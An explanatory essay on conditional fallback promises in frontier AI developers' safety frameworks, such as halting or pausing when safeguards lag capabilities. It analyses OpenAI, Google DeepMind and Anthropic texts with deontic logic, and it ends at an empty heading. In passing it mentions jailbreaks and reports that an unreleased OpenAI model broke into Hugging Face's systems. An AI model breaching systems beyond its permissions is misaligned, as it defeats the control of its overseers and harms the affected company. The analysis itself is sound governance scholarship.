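# Conditional fallback obligations in AI developers' safety commitments

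## What is a conditional fallback obligation?

A conditional fallback obligation is a promise or rule of the form "do X, or if not, then Y". For example, a library borrower must return a book on time or pay a fine, and someone who makes a promise should keep it or apologise. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have used this form for their most serious safety promises. A company typically promises that before it releases a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, it will have safeguards that stop people from using it that way, and that if the safeguards aren't ready, it will delay the release. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, calls such promises "if-then commitments" in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

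In such a promise, X is the main duty and Y is the fallback duty. A duty's trigger is the event or finding that brings it into force.

### The AI terms

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most advanced AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Training is the long computation that adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its weights, until the model performs well. Deployment means putting the model to use, either externally with customers or internally among the developer's own staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The separation matters because a developer that has promised only to delay a release may keep training the model and using it internally.

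Developers run capability tests, also called evaluations, to find out whether a model is dangerous. Karnofsky describes an ideal test in which novices are given basic equipment and the model, asked to produce and release a real weapon, and compared with a control group that has no model. Nobody can run that test, so most tests are much easier substitutes, such as questions about chemistry or biology. A model that does badly on an easy substitute is probably far from being a useful weapons adviser. A good score is harder to interpret, since the model may have memorised similar questions.

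Safeguards against misuse include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what users ask, and limiting who gets access. All of these can fail. For example, users have found "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its own rules. Developers also need separate safeguards against theft, because anyone who gets the model's weights can undo the refusal training.

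### One promise, taken apart

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI defines "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The framework tracks three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research) and sets two capability thresholds in each, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help novices create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without a human.

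The main duty is to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a High model, OpenAI must have these safeguards in place before release and security controls in place during development. For a Critical model, it must also have the safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

At High, the fallback is to delay release until safeguards are in place. At Critical it is much stricter, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has *specified* safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read alone, this wording would let OpenAI resume development before building the safeguards, which is much harder than specifying them. But elsewhere in the framework OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards during development, so the sensible reading is that it must build them before it resumes.

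A finding that the model has reached a threshold triggers the main duty, and a finding that the safeguards fall short triggers the fallback. Both findings are matters of judgment. OpenAI's automated tests, for example, have preset scores that indicate a model has reached a threshold, but the company decides based on all the evidence and treats any single test result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

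Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the CEO or a person the CEO designates, makes the final decision, which the Board may reverse. Leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without the group's participation. Outside experts may test and advise, but the framework gives no regulator or other outsider authority over the decision.

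The last part is the power to change the text, which here belongs to the same people. The advisory group reviews a proposed change, and its recommendation then goes through the ordinary decision process, which ends with the CEO or designee. OpenAI wrote when it published the framework in April 2025 that it expected to update the document again before any of its models became Critical. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical for cyberattacks, and announced that the framework would change. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed Astra at that level.

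A developer that can amend its promise just as the promise starts to constrain it could do so to suit itself, but it could also make the promise stricter. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), which goes further than the 2025 text. The power to amend isn't damning by itself, but it means that nobody can work out what OpenAI will owe next year from what it has promised this year.

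### Ranked duties and free choices

A promise to do "X, or if not, Y" can be read in two ways. On the ranked reading, the promiser owes X, and owes Y only because X has failed. A librarian would read "return the book on time or pay a fine" this way. On the free-choice reading, X and Y are equally good, and doing either one keeps the promise in full, as with "pay in cash or by card."

Philosophers call the Y of a ranked pair a contrary-to-duty obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* defines it as an obligation about what ought to be the case if something wrong is true. People sometimes neglect their duties, and it still matters what they do next.

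This sounds like common sense, and it turned out to be surprisingly hard to write down. Deontic logic, the formal study of obligation, started from the idea that something is obligatory if it happens in every morally perfect world. But there are presumably no apologies in a morally perfect world, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm* points out, since nobody there has done anything to apologise for. A logic of perfect worlds therefore has no room for a duty to apologise. Chisholm, an American philosopher, turned the difficulty into a puzzle in 1963. It has four sentences:

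1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones doesn't go.

The four sentences describe an ordinary situation. They are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. If O stands for "it ought to be that", *g* for "Jones goes" and *t* for "Jones tells them", the standard translation is O(*g*), O(*g* → *t*), ¬*g* → O(¬*t*), and ¬*g*. The first two formulas imply O(*t*), that Jones ought to tell them. The last two imply O(¬*t*), that he ought not to tell them. The standard logic rules out conflicting duties, so the translation makes the four sentences contradictory.

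One repair is to move the O to the front of the fallback and write O(¬*g* → ¬*t*). This removes the contradiction, but the fallback then carries no information, because it follows from O(*g*) alone. In any world where Jones goes, every statement beginning "if he doesn't go" is trivially true. The same reasoning would also show that it ought to be that if Jones doesn't go, he burns the neighbours' house down.

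The repaired formula, O(¬*g* → ¬*t*), is equivalent to O(*g* ∨ ¬*t*), "Jones ought to go or keep quiet", which is the free-choice form. Alf Ross identified the problem with that form in 1941. In standard deontic logic, a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* observes, burning the letter fulfils the second duty. Whatever satisfies X also satisfies "X or Y", but the reverse does not hold. Replacing a duty to do X with a duty to do X or Y therefore weakens it, unless Y guarantees X.

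For an AI developer, the difference between the ranked and free-choice readings is clearest in the case of theft. Suppose a company promises to have strong security for its weights by the time a model reaches a dangerous level, and to halt training if the security is late. The model reaches that level before the security is ready, and the company halts training. On the ranked reading, the company has failed to deliver the security on time. A thief could still reach the dangerous model's weights, so the company must keep building the security and explain to the public why it was late. On the free-choice reading, the company has kept its promise, because halting was one of two ways to do so. It can move the security team to other work and leave the weights where they are. The halt would look the same to an observer in both cases, but on the free-choice reading the company no longer owes the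 protection from theft that it promised.

Developers sometimes write an alternative to stopping into the commitment itself. In 2024 Google DeepMind promised that if a model reached its warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". The protocols were meant to ensure that no model reached a dangerous level without the right protections, so not every measure would count, but the company could choose them instead of stopping.

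Not every "or else" ranks one option above the other, though. OpenAI's promise not to release High models without safeguards is closer to a free choice than it looks. A company that permanently shelves such a model has kept the promise as written, and the public is about as safe from misuse of a shelved model as of a well-guarded one, provided that nobody steals it. The company must still maintain security controls after shelving the model. At the Critical level, the danger is already present during development, so the ranked reading seems clearly right.

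#### When the fallback takes over

Chisholm's puzzle led logicians to disagree about when a fallback starts to bind. Some hold that failure alone is enough, so Jones, who isn't going, now ought not to call. An example James Forrester gave in 1984 makes this hard to accept in general. If Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. But even if Doe is going to kill her, it hardly follows that he is obliged to kill her gently, when he could refrain from killing her. Others hold that the original duty and everything that follows from it survive Jones's failure, and that the conditional only ranks outcomes, so that among the worlds where Jones stays at home, the best are those where he doesn't call. Their critics ask what use a conditional duty is if nobody can ever act on it.

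A common compromise is that the fallback binds once the failure is settled, meaning that the person can no longer prevent it. This seems the right rule for safety promises. Under it, a developer that could still finish its safeguards in time can't switch to the fallback just by predicting that it won't finish them. If the safeguards are missing today and no effort today could supply them, the developer must halt today and keep working on them. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) gives an example with the same structure, in which a manager ought to review the budget and, if they don't review it, ought not to submit it. Withholding an unreviewed budget is right, but it doesn't fulfil the duty to review it.

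### Five kinds of fallback

Fallback obligations differ in what the party must do when the main obligation is not met. Five kinds are relevant to AI developers' safety commitments and to similar, older rules in labour and environmental law.

- An automatic severe consequence: OpenAI halts development of a Critical model if it has not specified adequate safeguards.
- A buy-out, which lets the party pay or compensate in place of the main duty: a borrower keeps the library book and pays the fine.
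- An infeasibility exception, which allows a weaker measure only where the party cannot carry out the stronger one: OpenAI brings in outside testers for some models "when available and feasible", and otherwise relies on its own tests.
- An explanation, as in "comply or explain" rules: a developer skips outside testing and publishes its reasons.
- A duty that depends on what others do: OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them.

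Some promises are hard to classify. The librarian sees the library fine as a penalty, while the borrower may see it as a rental charge, though the rule's wording is the same for both. OpenAI's promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments resembles "comply or explain", but OpenAI owes that reasoning whether or not it has departed from a commitment.

The clause about rivals is a release clause, a term that loosens a duty when something happens, and it combines several kinds of condition. To lower its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and admit the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim. In a conditional pause, other developers' conduct creates a duty instead, because a developer promises to stop if its competitors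 stop too.

For any of the five, Y can make X more likely in some circumstances and replace it in others. The same fallback can also create opposing incentives. A developer that faces a costly halt has a reason to build its safeguards early, but just as much reason to conclude that its model hasn't reached the threshold.

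## How do AI developers' safety frameworks use fallbacks?

### Where the promises came from

Developers have been writing fallbacks into published safety policies since 2023. That year METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed "responsible scaling policies", and Anthropic adopted the first one in September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* has since listed twelve developers with such a policy.

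Under METR's proposal, a developer would state in advance how capable a model it could handle safely with its current protections. If a model exceeded that limit and the developer couldn't quickly improve its protections, it would stop making its models more capable until the protections were sufficient. The proposal included this fallback from the start and applied it to development as well as release.

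Karnofsky's 2024 primer on if-then commitments uses the example of a model that can guide a novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. Few people today know enough to give such advice, but the model might give it to anyone, so the protections have to guard against both misuse and theft.

Karnofsky's case for seeking conditional commitments instead of an immediate pause rests largely on disagreement about timing. Some people expect a model that would trigger a fallback soon, and others think it is decades away or will never come. They are unlikely to agree on a pause today, but they might agree on what a developer should do if the model arrives. Sceptics give up little if they turn out to be right, and people who are worried get a promise before developers come under pressure to break it. In a 2023 essay, Karnofsky had favoured a worldwide pause in principle and defended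 these policies as a compromise.

The argument holds only if people who disagree about the future will recognise a dangerous model once it exists. If they still disagree about what the test results mean, the commitment only delays the dispute.

Governments took up the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable. The companies also promised to continue developing or deploying a model only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations could not keep the risk below them.

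The word "could" narrows the extreme case. It excludes a developer whose safeguards will be ready in six months and one whose safeguards would cost half its revenue, because both can still apply them. Both must keep the risk below the threshold in the meantime, but each company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has passed it. The commitments had no enforcement mechanism, so their main effect was to get companies to write frameworks. Meta, for example, presented its 2025 framework as in line with the commitments it had signed in Seoul.

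### A model that gets there early

If a model OpenAI was training turned out to be much better at biology than anyone had forecast, and the safeguards weren't finished, what would the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 require?

OpenAI might not notice that a model still in development poses a severe risk. Its framework applies mainly to deployments, including those of significant agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that only OpenAI's staff use. For a model still in development, OpenAI "will select an appropriate checkpoint" to test only if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. Those forecasts can miss a model with unexpected capabilities.

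If staff expect a model to reach the threshold, OpenAI "will start to work on safeguards" without waiting for a formal finding. This may be the most useful sentence in the framework, because a developer that starts early enough never needs the fallback. But it sets no deadline and no consequence for starting late.

Staff then run automated tests and send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or, at its discretion, recommend a "deep dive". A deep dive can include laboratory studies, attempts by human experts to misuse the model, and tests by outside organisations. The model has no formal rating while the group waits for the results, and the framework sets no time limit on the wait.

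#### At High

Suppose the group rates the model High. What OpenAI owes then depends on the subject:

- In biology and chemistry, it requires security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external deployment.
- In cybersecurity, it requires both of these, and also safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions) before large-scale internal deployment.
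- In AI self-improvement, the specific guidelines list only security controls.

OpenAI can therefore probably use the biology model internally before the misuse safeguards are ready, as long as the model's weights are secure. The framework isn't entirely clear on this. The biology guideline refers specifically to external deployment, but a general clause requires every High system to have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and the framework elsewhere counts some internal uses as deployments.

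To release the model, staff must write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the evidence that the safeguards work, the risk that remains, and any notable limits to that information. The advisory group can then recommend deployment, ask for more safeguard tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones or different deployment conditions.

None of those options is called "delay", but release is delayed if OpenAI hasn't yet met the conditions for it. "Different deployment conditions" could also mean giving the model only to customers whose identity and purposes OpenAI has checked, which the framework lists among its possible safeguards. The fallback at High may therefore be a smaller release. That could be safe if the checks are good, but it demands much less of OpenAI than holding the model back, and the group "will strive" to keep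 its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The CEO or the CEO's designee then decides, with powers that include "accepting any residual risks", meaning whatever danger remains after the safeguards.

#### At Critical

If the model is even more capable and the group rates it Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified Critical-standard safeguards. The framework contains no such standard, because its appendices describe example safeguards and required security practices only for High models. OpenAI would therefore have to write the Critical standard during the halt and then decide for itself whether that standard was good enough. The wording for cybersecurity is even looser, requiring the halt to last until OpenAI has specified "safeguards and security controls standards".

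However, one clause also requires additional safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. The main duty therefore starts before such a model reaches the threshold. As with the checkpoints, this helps only if the forecasts are good.

The framework also doesn't specify what has to halt. "Further development" could mean all training of models at this level, training of this particular model, or only those activities that lack adequate protection. A company that stops all frontier training loses months, but if it stops only unprotected activities, it can move its people to the protected ones. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company was pausing internal activities with its Astra model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which is close to the narrowest reading. But OpenAI had concluded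 only that it could not rule out Critical capability, so it was acting on weaker evidence than the framework's wording strictly required. In September, OpenAI described a Critical rating as requiring "stronger safeguards during development and before release" and did not mention a general halt.

### What OpenAI must do and what it may do

A framework can list many safety measures and still oblige the company to take very few of them. A 2025 study by Sam Coggins and colleagues states its conclusion in its title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*.

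Coggins and colleagues used affordance analysis, a method from the study of technology for examining what an object lets people do and how hard it pushes them. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, and a locked gate refuses entry. The team examined which actions the framework requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows, and compared the risks it covers with those in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of risks from AI.

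One study found that OpenAI's framework calls for evaluating only a small minority of the catalogued risks. The framework encourages the company to deploy systems with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm, in the study's terms, and allows the CEO to deploy more dangerous ones.

The finding about coverage seems the least damaging. OpenAI limits the framework to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, so most of a general catalogue of risks would fall outside it. A framework for catastrophes can reasonably leave out copyright. The "Medium" label is also awkward because version 2 dropped the terms "low" and "medium".

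The finding about the CEO is harder to rebut. Under the framework's strongly worded main duty, High systems "must have" sufficient safeguards before deployment, but whoever decides what is sufficient either wants to ship the product or was appointed by the person who does. A CEO who released a model with no safeguards would plainly break the promise, but one who released it with mediocre safeguards and called the remaining risk acceptable would have followed the procedure. The study's title therefore overstates things a little, because the framework does rule out some conduct. Still, it guarantees only a process and a judgment, not a particular level of protection.

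*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from AI Lab Watch, a site that scrutinises AI companies' safety practices, reaches a similar view by a different argument. It praises version 2 as better organised than its predecessor, and especially for covering misalignment during internal deployment. But it objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This is probably the most useful of the three criticisms, because OpenAI could fix the problem without giving up any control. For instance, it could promise not to release a model until a team of expert testers has tried and failed to break the safeguards in a stated amount of time.

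In its framework, OpenAI calls its lists of safeguards illustrative because many of the techniques "require further research". That's a fair reason not to fix the exact safeguards in advance, but a weaker one for not specifying how well they must work.

The commitments are even weaker where they involve outsiders. The advisory group "may opt" to get independent expert opinion, and OpenAI will have third parties test its safeguards if it thinks a deployment warrants it and good testing is available. The commitments to employees are firmer. Any employee can raise a suspected violation, and OpenAI "will track and appropriately investigate" it. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations, with limits for very sensitive information. These provisions give staff some way to notice that a fallback is due, which the public mostly lacks.

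### The version for regulators

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI described the *Preparedness Framework* as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The regulatory document covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the *Preparedness Framework*. It sorts capabilities into three tiers, and in biology and cybersecurity the top two closely match the *Preparedness Framework*'s High and Critical levels.

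Its fallback is weaker, though. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, the model "is not deployed" unless OpenAI adds mitigations that sufficiently minimise the risk. There is no explicit duty to halt development, even at the top tier. OpenAI promises to halt only in the document it wrote for itself. Here, OpenAI *may* approve a model for continued development where the risk is acceptable, which suggests that it shouldn't approve one where the risk is unacceptable, but the document doesn't state this.

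### Google DeepMind's acceptance test

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without protective measures. Below some of these, it defines "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant but less severe harms. The company also sets alert thresholds to detect when a model may soon reach a critical level.

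Reaching an alert threshold triggers an assessment, which leads to a response plan. Most plans will centre on safeguards. But if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. This can be reasonable, for example if a test turns out to be too easy, but it lets the company move a threshold after a model has reached it. The passage on response plans does not mention putting development on hold, which the company's 2024 commitment named as an option.

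The real fallback is in the conditions for accepting risk. If a model has reached a critical level for misuse, its risk is acceptable for "further development or deployment" if it meets two conditions, one on deployment safeguards and one on security. By implication, a model that doesn't meet both shouldn't be developed further or deployed. But the deployment condition applies "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". Google could therefore keep training a model that can help someone build a biological weapon, and let its staff use it, with no safeguards against misuse. For models that can do advanced AI research, the condition also covers high-risk internal deployment, but not further development.

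There's a reasonable case for the exemption. Misuse safeguards protect against outsiders, and outsiders can't use a model that Google hasn't released. What protects the world from an unreleased model is security, and here the company's condition does apply during development. It can meet the condition in any of three ways:

1. It has applied the security level that the framework recommends.
2. It otherwise judges its security adequate, for example because it matches what other models with similar capabilities have.
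3. It judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

This is the free-choice "or", and it has the same effect here as in Ross's letter example. A company that commits to "the recommended level, or whatever we judge adequate" is in practice committed only to whatever it judges adequate. The recommended level still gives the company's engineers a target, and critics can ask why the company fell short of it. But falling short doesn't break the commitment, so it doesn't trigger a fallback obligation.

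The company also says it "may" wait until a model reaches the level to determine the specific safeguards, because it can't always anticipate what models beyond the current frontier will need. This is sensible engineering, but it removes part of what Karnofsky wanted from an if-then commitment, which was to decide the "then" before commercial pressure arrived.

Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, judged the new version an improvement overall. It praised the tracked levels and a higher security standard for misuse risks, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups. It called the new governance section thin and noted that the company still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

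### The terms side by side

The table compares the OpenAI and Google DeepMind texts. The two OpenAI levels have separate rows because their fallbacks differ so much.

| Framework | Main duty | Trigger | Fallback duty | Who decides | How the text changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, High | "Must have" sufficient safeguards before deployment, and security controls during development | A finding that the model is High | Hold the release, or release on narrower terms | CEO or designee, with advice from an internal group; the Board may reverse | The group reviews changes and the CEO or designee decides |
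| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, Critical | The same, with sufficient safeguards during development too | A finding that the model is Critical; some duties start at a forecast | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified Critical-standard safeguards | As above | As above |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Reduce risks to "acceptable levels" | Remaining risk above that level | The model "is not deployed" without further mitigation; no explicit halt | OpenAI's internal process; its Irish subsidiary's board oversees EU risks | The legal team runs the process; two boards see material changes |
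| Google DeepMind, misuse | Acceptable risk before external deployment, and adequate security | A finding that the model has reached a tracked or critical level | No explicit halt; by implication, no release, and no further development if security is inadequate | An internal "governance function" | Periodic review; the company "may change" its approach |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | The same, extended to high-risk internal deployment | A finding that the model has reached a critical level | As above, extended to high-risk internal deployment | As above | As above |

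Both companies also let their required safeguards depend partly on what other developers have released, with OpenAI attaching more conditions.

METR's comparison covers many more developers. It treats a promise to halt deployment and a promise to halt development as separate elements, each applying when a dangerous capability appears before the protections are ready. The separation is useful because halting development burdens a company much more than withholding a release, and only one row of the table contains an explicit requirement to halt development.

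METR first compared three policies and found that all three companies *expressed intentions to explore* accountability mechanisms, such as oversight by a board or a third party. An intention to explore a mechanism is a very weak commitment, so two frameworks can share an element on METR's list but bind their developers to very different degrees.

### Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developers

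The earlier frameworks of Meta, Microsoft and xAI each had a different fallback. In the most drastic, from 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack if it could not mitigate the risk. This duty would not apply if a rival's model could enable the same attack, or if Meta thought it could mitigate the risk. At the next risk level down, Meta would keep the model unreleased while it worked on mitigations.

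Microsoft's original text, from February 2025, had a simpler trigger. If the company identified a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, it would pause development and deployment until mitigation methods had improved enough. This is one of the clearest fallbacks any large developer has written. On paper it is broader than OpenAI's halt because it applies even if the model hasn't reached the highest threshold, though Microsoft must first judge its own mitigations inadequate.

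xAI preferred numbers. The framework that xAI (2025) published in August of that year listed "thresholds, metrics, and procedures" that the company "may utilize". One of them was that a model should answer fewer than one in twenty of the dangerous requests in a test set. Outsiders can check a number more easily than a phrase like "sufficiently minimize". But a model can pass this test because it refuses politely worded requests, and still give way to a determined attacker. The verb matters as well, since a company that "may" use a threshold doesn't break its word by ignoring it. Among the steps xAI might take in an emergency, it listed temporarily shutting a system down. That fallback comes into play when a catastrophe is already threatening, much later than a capability test would trigger one.

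All three companies have since replaced these texts. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as significantly more rigorous than the original. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) dates from February. In June, xAI (2026) reorganised its evaluations around three kinds of model behaviour: how easily users can abuse the model, worrying tendencies such as deceiving people, and abilities that serve both good and harmful ends.

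The major Chinese developers have mostly not published safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), part of a comparison by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, named a framework for each of the five American and British developers it covered, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai's absence is the most notable because the company had promised to publish a framework when it signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu AI.

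The nearest Chinese equivalent is a risk management framework published in 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that builds its own models, and the consultancy Concordia AI. It sets yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for intolerable risk. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled deployment. If it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both. This structure is very close to an if-then commitment, an idea that China's largest commercial developers had not adopted by late 2025.

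### How often the texts change

A fallback is only useful if it's still in the document when a developer needs it, and developers revise these documents often. Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework in 23 months. xAI published three texts between August 2025 and June 2026, and in the second, xAI (2025) planned to "continuously review and adjust" its approach. Microsoft expects its framework to be "revised significantly over time".

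Safety frameworks clearly need some revision because the models change so fast, but it is hard to tell an improvement from a retreat. OpenAI's 2025 revision was arguably both. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model with more than a "medium risk". Staff repeated the capability tests with the safeguards switched on, and the resulting score decided whether OpenAI could release the model. In Version 2, OpenAI abandoned this approach as "flawed". The criticism was reasonable, since a model that has learned to refuse will do badly on such a test even though an attacker who gets past the refusals will find the dangerous ability still there. But OpenAI also replaced a definite ceiling with the standard "sufficiently minimize", which better describes what matters but is much harder for anyone else to check. Experts disagreed about the change at the time,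 according to Fortune.

The laws behind OpenAI's regulatory framework have made revisions somewhat more public by requiring OpenAI to publish material changes to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them. OpenAI also presents these changes "for oversight" to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, but it doesn't need their approval. A company could therefore weaken a fallback, act on the weaker version, and explain the change up to a month later.

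The *Preparedness Framework*, which contains the duty to halt, has no such publication rule. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework. The announcement followed the Astra findings and, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, a breach in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on two new models, still used the 2025 categories and the High and Critical levels.

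## What became of Anthropic's promise to pause?

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) between September 2023 and July 2026, so readers can trace how one fallback duty, to pause if safeguards fell behind capabilities, changed over time. Anthropic stated the duty plainly in 2023, made it easier to avoid in 2024, and replaced it in February 2026 with narrower promises that mostly depend on what competitors do.

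### The promise in 2023

The first version (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models at the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs that it could copy itself and keep running without human help.

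Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to have "containment measures", which mainly meant security against theft. Before anyone used the model, even inside the company, Anthropic also needed "deployment measures" against misuse. If its ability to build models grew faster than its ability to protect them, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP and said the company was adopting the RSP unilaterally.

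Anthropic also worked out how a pause would start and end. It would test a model during training every time its "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold, and it designed the tests to go off before the model became dangerous. If a test went off and the containment measures weren't ready, training had to stop while staff found out how dangerous the model was. What came next depended on the answer:

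- If the test was a false alarm, they would write a better one and amend the policy before continuing.
- If the model was close to the next level, training stayed paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the level, they would lock down the weights at once, and executives would decide whether to delete them.
- If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than earlier tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

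This is stricter than the halt OpenAI later promised for Critical models, which on its face lasts only until the company has specified the safeguards. Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause". That may have been the most practical clause, since a company that has spent its money expecting uninterrupted progress may not be able to afford to stop.

Anthropic left itself only limited ways out of the promise. It wrote that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk did not make it acceptable for its own to do so. It could imagine substantially loosening the policy in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. The board of directors could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company,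 but Anthropic expected most amendments to be incremental.

### Easier ways out

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, rewrote the fallback, and the new wording lasted through version 2.2 in May 2025. It applied when a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic couldn't implement immediately:

1. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that gave "the same level of assurance" but were faster or simpler. They might block some of the model's answers, for example, or move its weights to an isolated network.
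2. If interim measures couldn't reduce the risk enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model until it met the deployment standard. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights.
3. In the meantime, Anthropic would not train any model that was at least as capable. If a model in training reached that level, training would pause until the ASL-3 security standard was in place.

Anthropic's policy still included a pause in training, and the duty to delete weights was firmer than in 2023. But Anthropic would now withdraw a model or delete its weights only after a softer step had failed, and in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) it predicted that these actions "should rarely be necessary". The interim measures had to protect as well as the measures they replaced, but the two executives who approved them also judged whether they did. Among adequate measures, Anthropic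 would choose those that changed customers' experience least.

A footnote made a larger change. Under it, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. In return, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. This release clause rests on reasoning very close to what Anthropic had rejected a year earlier. In 2023 the example trigger was a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, but now an ordinary competitor with weak safeguards could be enough.

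The summary of changes that Anthropic attached to version 2.0 mentions neither the interim measures nor the footnote. It covers only "the most notable changes" and presents the update as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

Smaller changes are easier to trace, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, ends with a changelog that goes back to the beginning:

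- Version 2.0 extended the interval for retesting a model as its users and developers found better ways to draw out its abilities, from three months to six. Anthropic had missed the three-month deadline by three days, according to the update log kept by Anthropic (2026), which explains the longer interval as a way to avoid rushed testing.
- Version 2.0 also dropped the fixed safety margin between the tests and the real danger. The ability to copy itself no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically and became a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing.
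- Version 2.1 dropped the promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time Anthropic built models at the current one.
- Version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that process the weights, from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that same month.

Anthropic had a reason for each change, and some were good. A fixed safety margin, for example, assumes that tests are more precise than they are. But all of the changes made a pause less likely, either by delaying the trigger or by making the safeguards easier to finish.

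One change in version 2.0, however, made the policy stricter. Anthropic now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, so doubt about a model's abilities became a reason to apply safeguards.

### The rewrite of February 2026

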